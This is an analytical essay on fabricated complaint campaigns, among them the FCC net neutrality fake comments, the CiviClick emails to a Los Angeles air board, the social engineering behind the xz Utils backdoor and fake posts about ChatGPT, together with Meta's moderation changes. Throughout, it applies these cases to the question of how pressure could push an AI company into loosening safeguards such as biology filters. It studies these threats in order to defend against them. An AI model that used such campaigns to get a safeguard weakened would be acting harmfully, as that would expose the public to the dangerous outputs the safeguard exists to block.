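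False claims can also be hard to correct. Magee describes an experiment by the political scientist Adam Berinsky on the rumour that Barack Obama's health care law would create "death panels". Support for the law was 51% among people who hadn't read the rumour and 42% among those who had. A correction from a nonpartisan source raised support to 46%, and one from a Republican, whose party opposed the law, raised it to 48%. A correction from a Democrat lowered it further, to 37%. An AI company that denies a false complaint about its own product is in much the same position as the Democrat, so a denial from one of the company's usual critics would be more convincing.

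Changing people's opinions doesn't necessarily make them act. Levine and Kline, whose study is also in Magee's review, sent supporters of an environmental cause messages about the threat of climate change to their food or health. The messages strengthened people's views but reduced the number who signed a petition by 13% to 15%. Similarly, a user may come to believe a chatbot is absurdly cautious but keep paying for it.

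### Which findings apply to an AI company

The studies of legislators and regulators have different findings partly because they used different methods. Bergan could compare similar legislators who did and didn't receive messages, whereas the studies of regulators had to use campaigns that groups had chosen to run. If groups campaign mostly on difficult issues, a real benefit from campaigning might not show up in the results.

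The decisions were also different. A state legislator had to vote yes or no on a bill that few people were watching, and needed no special reason to change sides. An EPA rule has many technical parts, and the agency must be able to defend them in court using the law and the evidence it has collected. A letter that says "I value clean air" adds little to that defense.

Volume probably matters as well. Members of Congress were receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, so three more would hardly have stood out. The Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging 'No Longer Works'* reports a political scientist's finding that legislators tend to disregard messages that take little effort to send when they receive large numbers of them.

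An AI company has something in common with both kinds of official:

| | State legislator | Federal regulator | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of messages** | Often very few on an obscure bill | Sometimes more than a million on a controversial rule | Few about a specialised filter, many when a popular model changes |
| **What real senders can do** | Vote for someone else | Sue, or complain to Congress | Cancel, switch to a competitor or complain publicly |
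| **Need to justify the decision** | Mainly to voters | To courts, with evidence | Usually no public explanation for a small change |
| **How quickly it can act** | When the bill comes to a vote | Usually months or years | Within hours, if it only changes a threshold |
| **Means of checking the sender** | Can ask for an address in the district | Limited, because anyone may comment | Often has an account and a record of the request |

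The experiments on legislators are probably the better guide to complaints about a specialised safeguard, such as a filter on laboratory methods. Few people write about it, and a small team may be responsible for it. That team can change it without explaining itself to outsiders, so a dozen detailed complaints could influence its decisions.

A company that gets thousands of user complaints about a popular chatbot is in a position closer to the EPA's. The company's staff can't read every complaint closely, and they may acknowledge the complaints while giving more weight to a few technical reports. But the company won't have to show a court its evidence if it yields to the complaints. The EPA's legal duty to do so may explain much of its resistance to mass comments, so a company without that duty could be easier to influence.

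## Campaigns that investigators have traced

The messages in those studies came mostly from real people. Investigators have also uncovered campaigns in which someone invented the senders or signed real people's names without permission. None concerned an AI model that refused too much, but all involved real decisions, and for some there are records of who paid and what they wanted. Investigators have usually found it easier to show that messages were fake than that they changed the outcome, because the target often had other reasons to do what the campaign asked.

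### Net neutrality, 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, considered repealing its net neutrality rules. These stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The broadband industry had sued to block the rules and lost. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, a record, and repealed the rules.

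New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published an investigation of the comments in May 2021. *New York Attorney General* (Arbel, 2021), an Associated Press article on the findings, reports that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. James's office had obtained internal documents from the industry's campaign, so it didn't have to infer from the comments' wording who was behind them.

Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC, or about 50 cents each. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* reports that the group hired six marketing firms called lead generators, which were supposed to offer people rewards such as gift cards for taking part. Instead, the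 firms made up responses and signed them with the names of real consumers. According to Arbel, they copied names and addresses they already held, and one firm used personal details stolen in a data breach and posted online.

The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", and concluded that they had not broken New York law. But she found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's involvement. In Lyon and Maxwell's model the hidden sponsor knows exactly what it is buying, whereas here the sponsor paid for real supporters and its contractors made them up. An AI company could receive fabricated complaints in the same way if a trade association hired a firm to collect its members' experiences of wrongful refusals, then passed on in good faith complaints the firm had invented.

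Even more fake comments supported keeping the rules. A 19-year-old college student in California used automated software to submit more than 7.7 million of them under false names. The attorney general's office found another 1.6 million, many with postal addresses outside the United States, but could not trace their source.

In total, about 9.3 million fake comments supported keeping the rules and 8.5 million supported repealing them. If the FCC had simply counted comments, the fakes would have pushed it slightly towards keeping the rules, so their number can't explain the repeal.

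The FCC would probably have repealed the rules without any fake comments, because an agency normally asks for comments on a change it has itself proposed. The industry's comments may still have made the repeal easier for the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, to defend. The internal documents describe the aim as giving Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Potter described the same kind of political cover at the Environmental Protection Agency.

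The fake comments were exposed too late to affect the FCC's decision. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* notes that the outlet investigated millions of them in 2019, two years after the proceeding. Jessica Rosenworcel, the FCC's acting chairwoman when the attorney general's report came out, said it had been clear during the repeal that something was wrong, but the agency went ahead with it anyway.

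Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million and change their practices. That is slightly more than the whole campaign cost, but the industry group paid none of it. A penalty that comes years later and falls on contractors gives a sponsor little reason to supervise them. Some of the firms had also submitted more than a million comments and messages in other campaigns aimed at federal and state officials. The attorney general recommended that agencies block unauthorised bulk submissions and hold advocacy groups and their vendors responsible for comments they submit on other people's behalf.

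### Gas heaters in Southern California, 2025

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. According to Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025), zero-emission models would have had to make up 30% of manufacturers' sales in 2027 and 90% by 2036, and manufacturers would have paid a surcharge on gas appliances sold beyond those limits. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

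Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. An agenda item usually draws only a handful of comments. On June 6, 2025, the board voted 7 to 5 against the rules, and South Coast AQMD's *Proposed Amended Rules (PAR) 1111 and 1121* confirms that the older, weaker versions stayed in force.

The Los Angeles Times later obtained records of the emails through public records requests, and district staff corroborated them. The newspaper's investigation, reprinted by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick for the campaign. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, one of the main opponents of the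 rules. Klink didn't answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid.

#### What was fake

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region and generated over 20,000 messages. If each message came from a different person who agreed to send it, about 4% of those contacted took part, and it was an ordinary pressure campaign.

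Some of the emails don't fit that account. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. One thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his staff had written. When the district contacted a sample of the named senders, only five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the messages. CiviClick therefore probably submitted at least some emails without the named senders' consent, but nobody knows whether it submitted a few dozen or many thousands this way.

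AI's role is even less certain. The headline of the reprinted investigation calls the comments AI-generated, but the article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Clevinger has since denied using AI to write these emails, though he confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district never definitively concluded that AI had written the comments.

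Whether the named residents had agreed to the emails mattered more to the board than whether a person or a machine had drafted them. SB 1159, a bill introduced in the California Senate in February 2026, would let public agencies ignore comments generated by AI. The bill wouldn't help with an email that a person wrote and signed with someone else's name. It could also lead agencies to discard sincere opinions that residents used a chatbot to express.

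#### Whether the emails changed the vote

Klink claimed in a sponsored magazine article that CiviClick's platform had "made the ultimate difference", but a consultant who sells campaigns has an obvious reason to say so. Agency insiders also told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. They were in a better position to know, but the newspaper's article doesn't name them or describe a board member who changed position. A district spokeswoman said she could not comment on whether the campaign had influenced the board.

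The board had other reasons to reject the rules. The day before the vote, Bill Essayli, the top federal prosecutor in the region, threatened to sue if the board passed them. LAist's *Southern California air quality regulators reject plan* reports that some members cited this threat as one of their reasons for voting no.

Klink counted almost 40 local governments that also opposed the rules, along with almost 100 business and community groups. Community Forward Redlands' *Air board rejects proposed rules phasing out gas-powered appliances* describes one city council that voted 4 to 1 to send a letter of opposition. The local governments' objections probably carried weight, because all seven board members who voted no were mayors, deputy mayors or county supervisors. Some of the local opposition resulted from lobbying. Takemura reports that Southern California Gas and its allies spread misleading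 information about the rules and urged mayors and other officials to speak against them.

The majority's stated reason was cost. KVCR News' *AQMD rejects rules to phase out gas heaters, appliances* (2025) reports that the board argued the change would burden households and businesses already struggling with expenses. One of the seven, Victor Manuel Perez, repeated this argument in a statement that the Office of Supervisor V. Manuel Perez published three days later. More than 200 people had signed up to speak at the meeting, including many opponents who raised cost.

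The Legal Planet article is by an environmental law centre's communications director, who watched the whole six-hour meeting. He supported the rules and blamed their defeat on misleading claims by the gas industry, but he doesn't mention the emails. He quotes Carlos Rodriguez, a board member who voted no, as saying that some constituents were "ready to run him out of town". Rodriguez may have been referring to the emails or to people he had met. A board member who thought the emails confirmed what local opponents were already saying would also have found it hard to separate the emails from the local opposition.

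The rules would have passed if two of the seven who voted against them had voted in favor. The emails could have changed two votes, but the legal threat, pressure from local governments and worry about cost could have done so without them. The evidence shows at most that the emails added to these other pressures.

#### Similar campaigns elsewhere

In a roughly comparable campaign near San Francisco, a business-backed coalition used another platform, Speak4, to email the board of the Bay Area Air District, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten of the emails carried the names of people who had not consented. One of them, Anthony Clewis, told the newspaper, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

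The Bay Area board kept its rule on water heaters. In *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026), Evergreen Action, a group that supported the rule, welcomed the board's decision in May 2026 to move forward. In November the board delayed the requirement by a year and exempted some low-income property owners, according to the Bay Area Air District. Nothing links the delay to the emails. The two boards faced different local politics, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the messages, but the Bay Area case shows that such a campaign doesn't always defeat a rule.

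Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to constituents who had apparently written in support of a gas pipeline, and the constituents didn't know what the commissioners were referring to. Takemura reports that CiviClick is also facing scrutiny over that campaign.

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the Southern California and Bay Area emails. No formal investigation had begun by mid-March, according to Takemura, and none has been publicly reported since. It is therefore still unknown who paid for the Southern California campaign, how many residents' names it misused and whether anyone broke the law.

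### xz Utils, 2022

The campaign involving xz Utils, a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system, was the smallest of these but may have had the greatest effect on its target. Lasse Collin had maintained the program for years as an unpaid hobby. In February 2024 a contributor using the name Jia Tan hid a backdoor in it that would have let an attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor the next month after noticing that a program was using more processing power than it should. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems.

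Jia Tan could add the backdoor because Collin had handed over some control of the project. Engineers and security researchers used public mailing lists and the program's change history to reconstruct how this happened. The fullest chronology is Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

Jia Tan began in October 2021 by sending small, harmless improvements. In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar started complaining that Collin was too slow to accept such contributions, although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's. Kumar sent about six messages in two months, some of them insulting. In May, a person using the name Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of the program still had a maintainer.

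Collin apologised for the delays. He said he had long-term mental health problems, that the project was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Ens sympathised but told him that "the community desires more" and suggested handing over part of the work. By the end of June 2022, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". By December, Jia Tan could add code directly, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published a new version of the program.

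#### Were the complainants fake?

Nobody has identified the people behind these names, so the claim that they worked together is an inference. Cox thinks Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities created to pressure Collin. Cox cites the security journalist Brian Krebs, who noted that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else online, even in stolen data. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis from the security company Kaspersky, adds that the addresses followed similar naming patterns and that Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens made similar mistakes in English.

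The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* examined accounts at Proton Mail, an encrypted email service. The accounts' encryption keys dated from the day of the user's first message to the group or a few days earlier. But a user can replace a key, so an account may be older than its key.

Each of these clues has an innocent explanation, though coordination is more probable. Programmers who care about privacy often use a separate address for each project, and many people make similar mistakes in a second language. Securelist also considers the possibility that Kumar and Ens complained independently, that Jia Tan earned the role honestly, and that someone manipulated Jia Tan into adding the backdoor in 2024. But this would require several strangers to appear on a quiet mailing list, press for the same change and then disappear, all by coincidence.

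#### Did the complaints work?

Cox writes that the pressure on Collin "worked." The order of events makes it hard to tell how much difference it made. Collin mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on May 19, 2022, the same day Ens first wrote and before the harshest messages. Kumar's complaints had already started, but Collin also had a genuine reason to want help, and Jia Tan had been doing useful work for months. The complaints probably sped up a change Collin was already considering, and may have discouraged him from looking for someone else.

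The complaints were also partly true. Updates were slow, and Collin said so himself. He could have verified every complaint about delays and still handed control to an attacker, because the danger lay in the proposed solution and who would benefit from it.

In a second episode, in March 2024, an account under the name Hans Jansen asked Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the latest release of xz Utils, which contained the backdoor. Two other new accounts supported the request. One said that the version then in use was causing test failures, which the new release would fix. Such failures were real. The earlier backdoored release had been setting off errors in a tool that programmers use to find memory faults, and the new release fixed those errors.

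A long-standing Debian contributor questioned whether an outsider should be making such a large change. One of the new accounts quickly replied that fixing the fault should take priority over a "policy debate". Debian adopted the release on March 27, two days after Jansen's request, and removed it a day later when Freund reported what he had found. Anyone who tested the reported fault would have reproduced it without learning whether the suggested fix was safe. Similarly, a company that reproduces a wrongful refusal still has to decide whether the complainant's requested change is the right remedy.

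### False complaints about ChatGPT

In late 2025, a group of X accounts began posting variations of an invented story about a ChatGPT data breach, in which supposed victims said the breach had damaged their lives. This is the closest of these campaigns to a fabricated one about overcautious AI, because it targeted an AI company and the complaints described personal experiences with its product.

OpenAI judged that the X accounts posting about stolen data were probably part of a network linked to China, which it was investigating for posts about American technology policy and tariffs. It had banned ChatGPT accounts that wrote some of the policy and tariff posts. But none of the posts about stolen data appeared to contain text from its models, so it had to rely on the X accounts' public behavior. They often reposted or replied to accounts in the tariffs campaign. Once, accounts from both groups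 quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. The accounts that quoted it were all created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

OpenAI was investigating its own critics, so it had an interest in finding that they were fake. X appears to have suspended the accounts independently, which gives the finding some outside support. The link to China is less certain than the conclusion that the accounts were inauthentic, because it depends mainly on the accounts' contact with the other group.

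The campaign seems to have achieved nothing. Most of the posts received little or no response, and OpenAI found no sign that the claims had spread beyond X or that genuine accounts with large followings had repeated them. It placed the campaign in the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence campaign spreads. OpenAI doesn't mention changing anything about ChatGPT in response.

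This failure is only limited evidence about complaints of overcaution. The posts seemed designed to damage OpenAI's reputation and contained no request to loosen a safeguard. A company also has strong reasons to investigate a claim about stolen data before acting, whereas a claim about an irritating refusal may match what its staff already believe. And the posts needed an audience to do damage, but a complaint sent through a support form needs only one reader, so a campaign there could influence a company without registering on the Breakout Scale.

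OpenAI compares the operation with earlier campaigns against mining companies. In 2022 a network of fake accounts attacked Lynas Rare Earths over its planned processing plant in Texas, and later attacked two other companies after they announced projects in North America. Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant concluded that the network aimed to damage companies that challenged China's dominance in rare earths. These cases make it more plausible that a state would use fake critics against a foreign AI company, but they provide no evidence that this would change the company's decisions.

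The campaign against data centres described earlier, which OpenAI reported on the same day, made a complaint that had more truth to it. According to OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), its operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds, complained that AI was raising household electricity bills, and linked to genuine news stories about power prices. OpenAI gives no measure of how many people the posts reached or persuaded, so we can't tell from this case whether a campaign works better when the grievance is real.

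People can also fabricate complaints to push a company to be stricter. OpenAI's *Tort Report* (2024) describes a small number of accounts, working mainly in Vietnamese, that used ChatGPT to write complaints about posts by independent Vietnamese media. The complaints were apparently meant for Facebook's and YouTube's forms for reporting content that breaks their rules. Most were vague, saying without evidence that a video violated the rules, because the users had given ChatGPT only the video's title and description.

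OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had submitted the complaints. The posts it could identify were still online, so any complaints about them had failed to get them removed. This is weak evidence that the platforms can resist such complaints, since they may never have received any. The evidence also predates the current generation of models, which can examine a video and write a specific complaint about it.

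### Why some campaigns got what they wanted

| Campaign | Fake or suspected fake messages | What the target did | Probable effect of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Net neutrality, for repeal** | 8.5 million | Repealed the rules | Gave cover for a decision that the chairman probably favoured already |
| **Net neutrality, against repeal** | 9.3 million | Repealed the rules anyway | None visible |
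| **Southern California heaters** | An unknown share of more than 20,000 | Rejected the rules | Added to several other pressures |
| **xz Utils, 2022** | About eight | Shared control with the attacker | Probably hastened the handover |
| **ChatGPT data claims** | Number not published | No reported change | None visible |
| **Vietnamese media reports** | Possibly none submitted | Left the known posts online | None visible |

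The number of fake messages doesn't by itself explain these results. The largest set of fakes supported the losing side, while about eight emails helped persuade Collin. He was working alone on a project he had little energy for, with no colleague to ask whether the complainants were real or point out that most users weren't complaining. The FCC had staff, lawyers and years of public argument to draw on, so more messages, even millions, were little help in deciding what to do.

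Isolation can't be the whole explanation, because Debian has many contributors and still adopted the compromised release within two days, even though one of them objected in public. The request looked like routine maintenance, and the release was supposed to fix a real fault. People may accept a small technical change on less evidence than they would want for a major decision, even when the small change does more harm. An adjustment to a filter's threshold could look just as routine.

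The successful campaigns also asked for something the target was already inclined to do. Collin wanted help, Pai's agency had proposed the repeal, and several members of the air board worried about cost or a lawsuit. Such a campaign only has to make a step the target is considering seem urgent or popular. Its influence is also hard to measure, because the target might have taken the same step a little later without it. An AI company with a commercial reason to refuse fewer requests is in a similar position to these targets.

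These cases are too few and too unusual to show how often fabrication succeeds. Investigators examined the net neutrality and air-quality campaigns because of the extraordinary number of messages, and they looked into the emails to Collin only after Freund found the backdoor. If Jia Tan had never added one, the complaints would probably still look like ordinary impatience. Small campaigns that succeed without causing visible damage are the least likely to be discovered, so the known cases may make fabricated campaigns look larger and less effective than they usually are.

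Even when investigators uncovered a campaign, they did so long after the target had acted. The attorney general's findings came more than three years after the net neutrality repeal, the Los Angeles Times investigation about eight months after the air board's vote, and the discovery of the xz Utils backdoor almost two years after the emails to Collin. An AI company can restore a filter's old setting within hours of learning that complaints were false, but it can't retract the answers its model gave in the meantime.

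## The history of pressure on social media moderation

A complaint campaign can change a company's rules without inventing people. For about a decade, American conservatives have accused social media companies of suppressing their views. Politicians and commentators did so under their own names, and many users really had lost posts or accounts, though the reason was disputed. Facebook gave in to some of these complaints after its own investigation had failed to support them, and in 2025 its parent company, Meta, loosened its rules much further.

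### Trending Topics

Trending Topics was a list of popular news subjects beside Facebook's main feed. An algorithm proposed the topics, and contract workers accepted them or set them aside. In May 2016 the website Gizmodo, citing two anonymous former workers, reported that the team routinely removed articles from right-wing sources. *False Accusation* (Barrett and Sims, 2021), a New York University report on such claims, says that other former workers denied it.

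The chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee asked for an explanation, and Facebook (2016) replied by letter. Its investigators had interviewed all current reviewers and some former ones, and had checked records of more than 600 decisions on the subjects named in the press. Reviewers had accepted the Republican senator Ted Cruz as a topic more than 160 times. They had never accepted the conservative comedian Steven Crowder, but one reviewer had recommended his video to colleagues in internal messages as "news we need". In a wider sample of more than 3,000 decisions, reviewers had approved liberal and conservative topics at virtually identical rates.

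The wider sample covered only the previous 90 days, so it missed the period before July 2015, when reviewers could accept a topic only if its first 12 posts included one from a news organisation, a primary source or a verified account. Facebook conceded that this rule may have delayed or excluded stories that major news organisations weren't covering. It could have excluded a story popular only on small conservative sites even if no reviewer acted from political motives. So the former workers may have noticed a real problem but misjudged its cause.

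Facebook said it had found no systematic bias, but it changed the feature. It stopped using a list of ten major outlets to decide which topics deserved more prominence, and a list of more than 1,000 outlets to judge how well sourced a story was. It also promised to stop letting reviewers set a topic aside because it came from an "unreliable" website, since this gave them too much discretion.

In August 2016 Facebook automated more of its Trending feature. The company said in *Search FYI* that this would let it cover more topics in more countries. Barrett and Sims say that Facebook also fired the Trending staff. Fortune (2016) reported that a fake story about the Fox News presenter Megyn Kelly appeared in the list days later.

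Facebook had just given up one of its grounds for rejecting such a fake story. But it had kept some human reviewers, and one fake story doesn't prove that hoaxes became more common. The complaints almost certainly caused the first changes, because Facebook's letter presented those changes as its answer to them. It is less clear what part the complaints played in the feature's closure. Hardiman (2018), in *Removing Trending From Facebook*, wrote that Facebook closed the feature because it had become less useful, and that it accounted for less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers.

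### Evidence on political bias

Facebook later asked Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, to investigate whether it was biased against conservatives. With the help of a law firm, he interviewed more than 130 people and organisations. In his 2019 report, he described their concerns and said that Facebook had significant work left to do, but according to Barrett and Sims he pointed to no evidence of actual bias. Interviews can show what people object to, but to find out whether moderators treated conservatives unfairly, Kyl would have needed to examine a sample of their decisions.

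Some complaints concerned a fault that anyone could see. In 2018 several Republican politicians stopped appearing as suggestions when people began typing their names into Twitter's search box, and President Trump accused the company of "shadow banning" them. Twitter fixed the problem within a day and said it had affected about 600,000 accounts, including those of some Democrats. Its system had apparently marked down accounts that low-quality or abusive users interacted with. Only Twitter could see how its system worked, so outsiders had to take much of this explanation on trust.

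Barrett and Sims reviewed these and other episodes and called the claim of anti-conservative bias "a falsehood with no reliable evidence to support it". They relied partly on engagement figures (likes, comments and shares). In the last two months of the 2020 presidential campaign, Trump received 87% of the 307 million interactions with the two candidates' Facebook pages. This is good evidence that Facebook wasn't silencing Trump, but weaker evidence that it treated conservatives fairly, because nobody knows how much engagement they would have had under different rules.

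The law professor Jonathan Turley (2021), in *The NYU Study*, said Barrett and Sims's report mostly asserted its conclusions and lacked hard data. He also noted that conservatives had objected to its funding from Craig Newmark, whose foundation Barrett and Sims thank for financial support. The criticism of the data is fair, because Barrett and Sims acknowledge that no empirical study had settled the question. They could reasonably call the claim unsupported, but they had not shown it to be false.

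The critics also had some good arguments. At Facebook, Google and Twitter, more than 90% of political donations in the 2020 election cycle went to Democrats. This shows there was an opportunity for bias, though contractors outside the United States made many of the routine decisions. The companies also held the data that could have settled the matter, and Barrett and Sims themselves urged them to release enough of it for researchers to check whether the companies removed posts for ideological reasons. Without that data, conservatives could hardly have proved bias even if it existed.

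The critics' strongest single example dates from three weeks before the 2020 election, when the New York Post published a story about the business dealings of Joe Biden's son Hunter. Facebook reduced the story's distribution and Twitter blocked it. Twitter first cited its rule against hacked material, then narrowed that rule under criticism, then said the problem was personal information in the article. Barrett and Sims consider the decisions reasonable but the process mystifying. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, later called the block a mistake. When a company changes its reason after acting, people have good grounds to doubt the first reason, but they can't tell from one bad decision how the company treats millions of ordinary users.

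#### Unequal results from a neutral rule

Platforms suspended conservatives more often than liberals, and many conservatives concluded from this that the platforms were biased. A rule that ignores politics can also produce this gap if one group breaks it more often. As an invented example, suppose a platform suspends 30% of users who often share false news and 2% of everyone else. If 60% of one group and 10% of another often share false news, the platform will suspend 18.8% of the first group and 4.8% of the second.

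The real figures from Twitter were similar. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half of them supporting Trump and half supporting Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, but the Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites.

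To guard against bias in the ratings of the news sites, the researchers used two sets, one from eight professional fact-checkers and one from groups of ordinary people balanced by political party. They found the same pattern with both.

The study doesn't rule out bias at Twitter, and the researchers don't claim it does. They knew which sites people had linked to, but not which rule each suspended user had broken. A biased company could have produced the same gap, especially if it judged borderline cases differently. Testing for bias would require comparing how Twitter treated conservatives and liberals who had broken the same rule in the same way.

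Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used Community Notes instead of professional fact-checkers. Community Notes is a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users propose corrections to posts. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. Of 218,382 notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, 60% were on posts by Republicans. Among the 19,569 notes rated helpful, the share was 70%. If Democrats had simply been targeting their opponents, the share should have fallen once people from both sides had voted.

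Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample, so Republicans weren't posting more. However, posts that more people see may attract more notes, and the researchers didn't adjust the 70% figure for that. Their result also concerns X under Elon Musk, not the Twitter of 2020. Even so, given the two studies together, unequal suspensions are very weak evidence of bias.

The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards. A filter for dangerous biology will block biologists more often than other users, so biologists will complain more. The filter might be blocking too much of their harmless work, but the extra complaints wouldn't show that the company is biased against them.

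#### Concessions without proof

Facebook made concessions despite the lack of evidence for bias. Barrett and Sims cite press reports that in 2017 and 2018 it planned to favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers. Joel Kaplan, a Republican who ran its Washington office, warned that this would hurt conservative publishers most. When an analysis confirmed this, Facebook adjusted the algorithm to reduce the effect. In 2020, NBC News reported from leaked documents that staff had removed misinformation penalties from conservative pages to try to avoid a backlash.

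If these reports are accurate, political pressure led Facebook to enforce its rules less strictly against the people who complained most. The pressure could work even if Facebook's managers didn't believe the complaints. When groups break the rules at different rates, a company can penalise them equally only by treating the same behaviour differently.

### Meta's changes in 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would remove fewer posts. It said it would require more confidence before removing a post, and would usually wait for someone to report a less serious violation before acting on it. It also dropped some restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender, and moved to replace professional fact-checking in the United States with its own version of Community Notes.

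Meta justified the changes partly by its error rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that in December 2024 the company was removing millions of posts a day, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, excluding removals in large spam attacks. If the estimate is right, many ordinary complaints about over-removal were justified, but it does not show whether the mistakes fell more heavily on conservatives.

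The timing of Meta's changes was plainly political. Trump was about to return to office, and Kaplan had just replaced Nick Clegg as Meta's head of policy. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, the speech announcing the changes, Zuckerberg (2025) said that governments and traditional media had pushed for more and more censorship. Tech Policy Press noted that Meta timed the announcement to coincide with Kaplan's interview on the Fox News programme "Fox & Friends". Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* suggested that the changes were partly marketing to "an audience of one".

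Politics may not have been the only reason. In a post quoted by The National News Desk, Clegg had already said that Meta's error rates were "too high", though he too was writing after Trump's election. Meta could have had a real problem with mistakes for years, and the election could have given it a reason to fix the problem.

FIRE, a free-speech group, said Meta's changes matched its own proposals. The digital-rights group EFF supported efforts to make fewer mistakes but objected that Meta was loosening its rules selectively, particularly by allowing more hostile speech about LGBTQ people. Because Meta acted to reduce mistakes and permitted more kinds of speech at the same time, it is hard to tell which decision caused what followed.

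#### Fewer mistakes

Meta said it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a cut of more than 75% by August. Some of this reduction would have happened even if Meta's judgement had not improved because, as Social Media Today pointed out, a company that removes fewer posts will make fewer wrongful removals. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. If the proportion of mistakes had stayed the same, mistakes in that category would have fallen by 54%.

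A better measure is precision, the share of removals that were correct. Reviewers estimate it by checking a sample of removed posts, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

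The December 2024 estimate implied a precision of 80% to 90%, so Meta may have improved. But the comparison is unreliable because the earlier estimate excluded large spam attacks, while the method in Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) appears to include spam. Mistakes also remained numerous. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook in its third-quarter figures for 2025, and the users affected would have had good reason to complain.

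#### More harmful content

To track the harmful posts it leaves up, which precision doesn't measure, Meta estimates prevalence, the percentage of content views that are views of posts breaking its rules. It has described prevalence as mostly stable since January 2025, with violent and graphic content on Facebook as the main exception. The figures for the third and fourth quarters of 2025 come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and the other figures come from the reports already mentioned.

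| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Late 2024** | 0.06–0.07% | Before the new policy |
| **Early 2025** | About 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was working to reduce mistakes |
| **Second quarter of 2025** | Higher, by an amount not stated in the summary | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| **Third quarter of 2025** | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
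| **Fourth quarter of 2025** | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| **Second quarter of 2026** | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the real world |

On these figures, the share of views tripled in 18 months. The new policy should not be blamed for the whole increase, because reviewers began labelling samples differently in 2025 and Meta planned to use AI for some of the measurement from 2026. Even routine corrections can be large compared with the changes in question. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) records that the company once raised a published figure for violent content from 0.05–0.06% to about 0.07%.

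The most useful evidence is Meta's statement that violent content rose in the second quarter of 2025 because of changes it had made to reduce mistakes. The rise is an example of the trade-off between false positives and false negatives. The company had the internal data, and the admission was against its interest. Meta said it had since taken steps to limit the increase.

Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how people weigh the two kinds of error. The first increase was small, as Meta said, from about 6.5 views in 10,000 to 9. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* described the same numbers but gave more attention to the increase than to the fall in mistakes.

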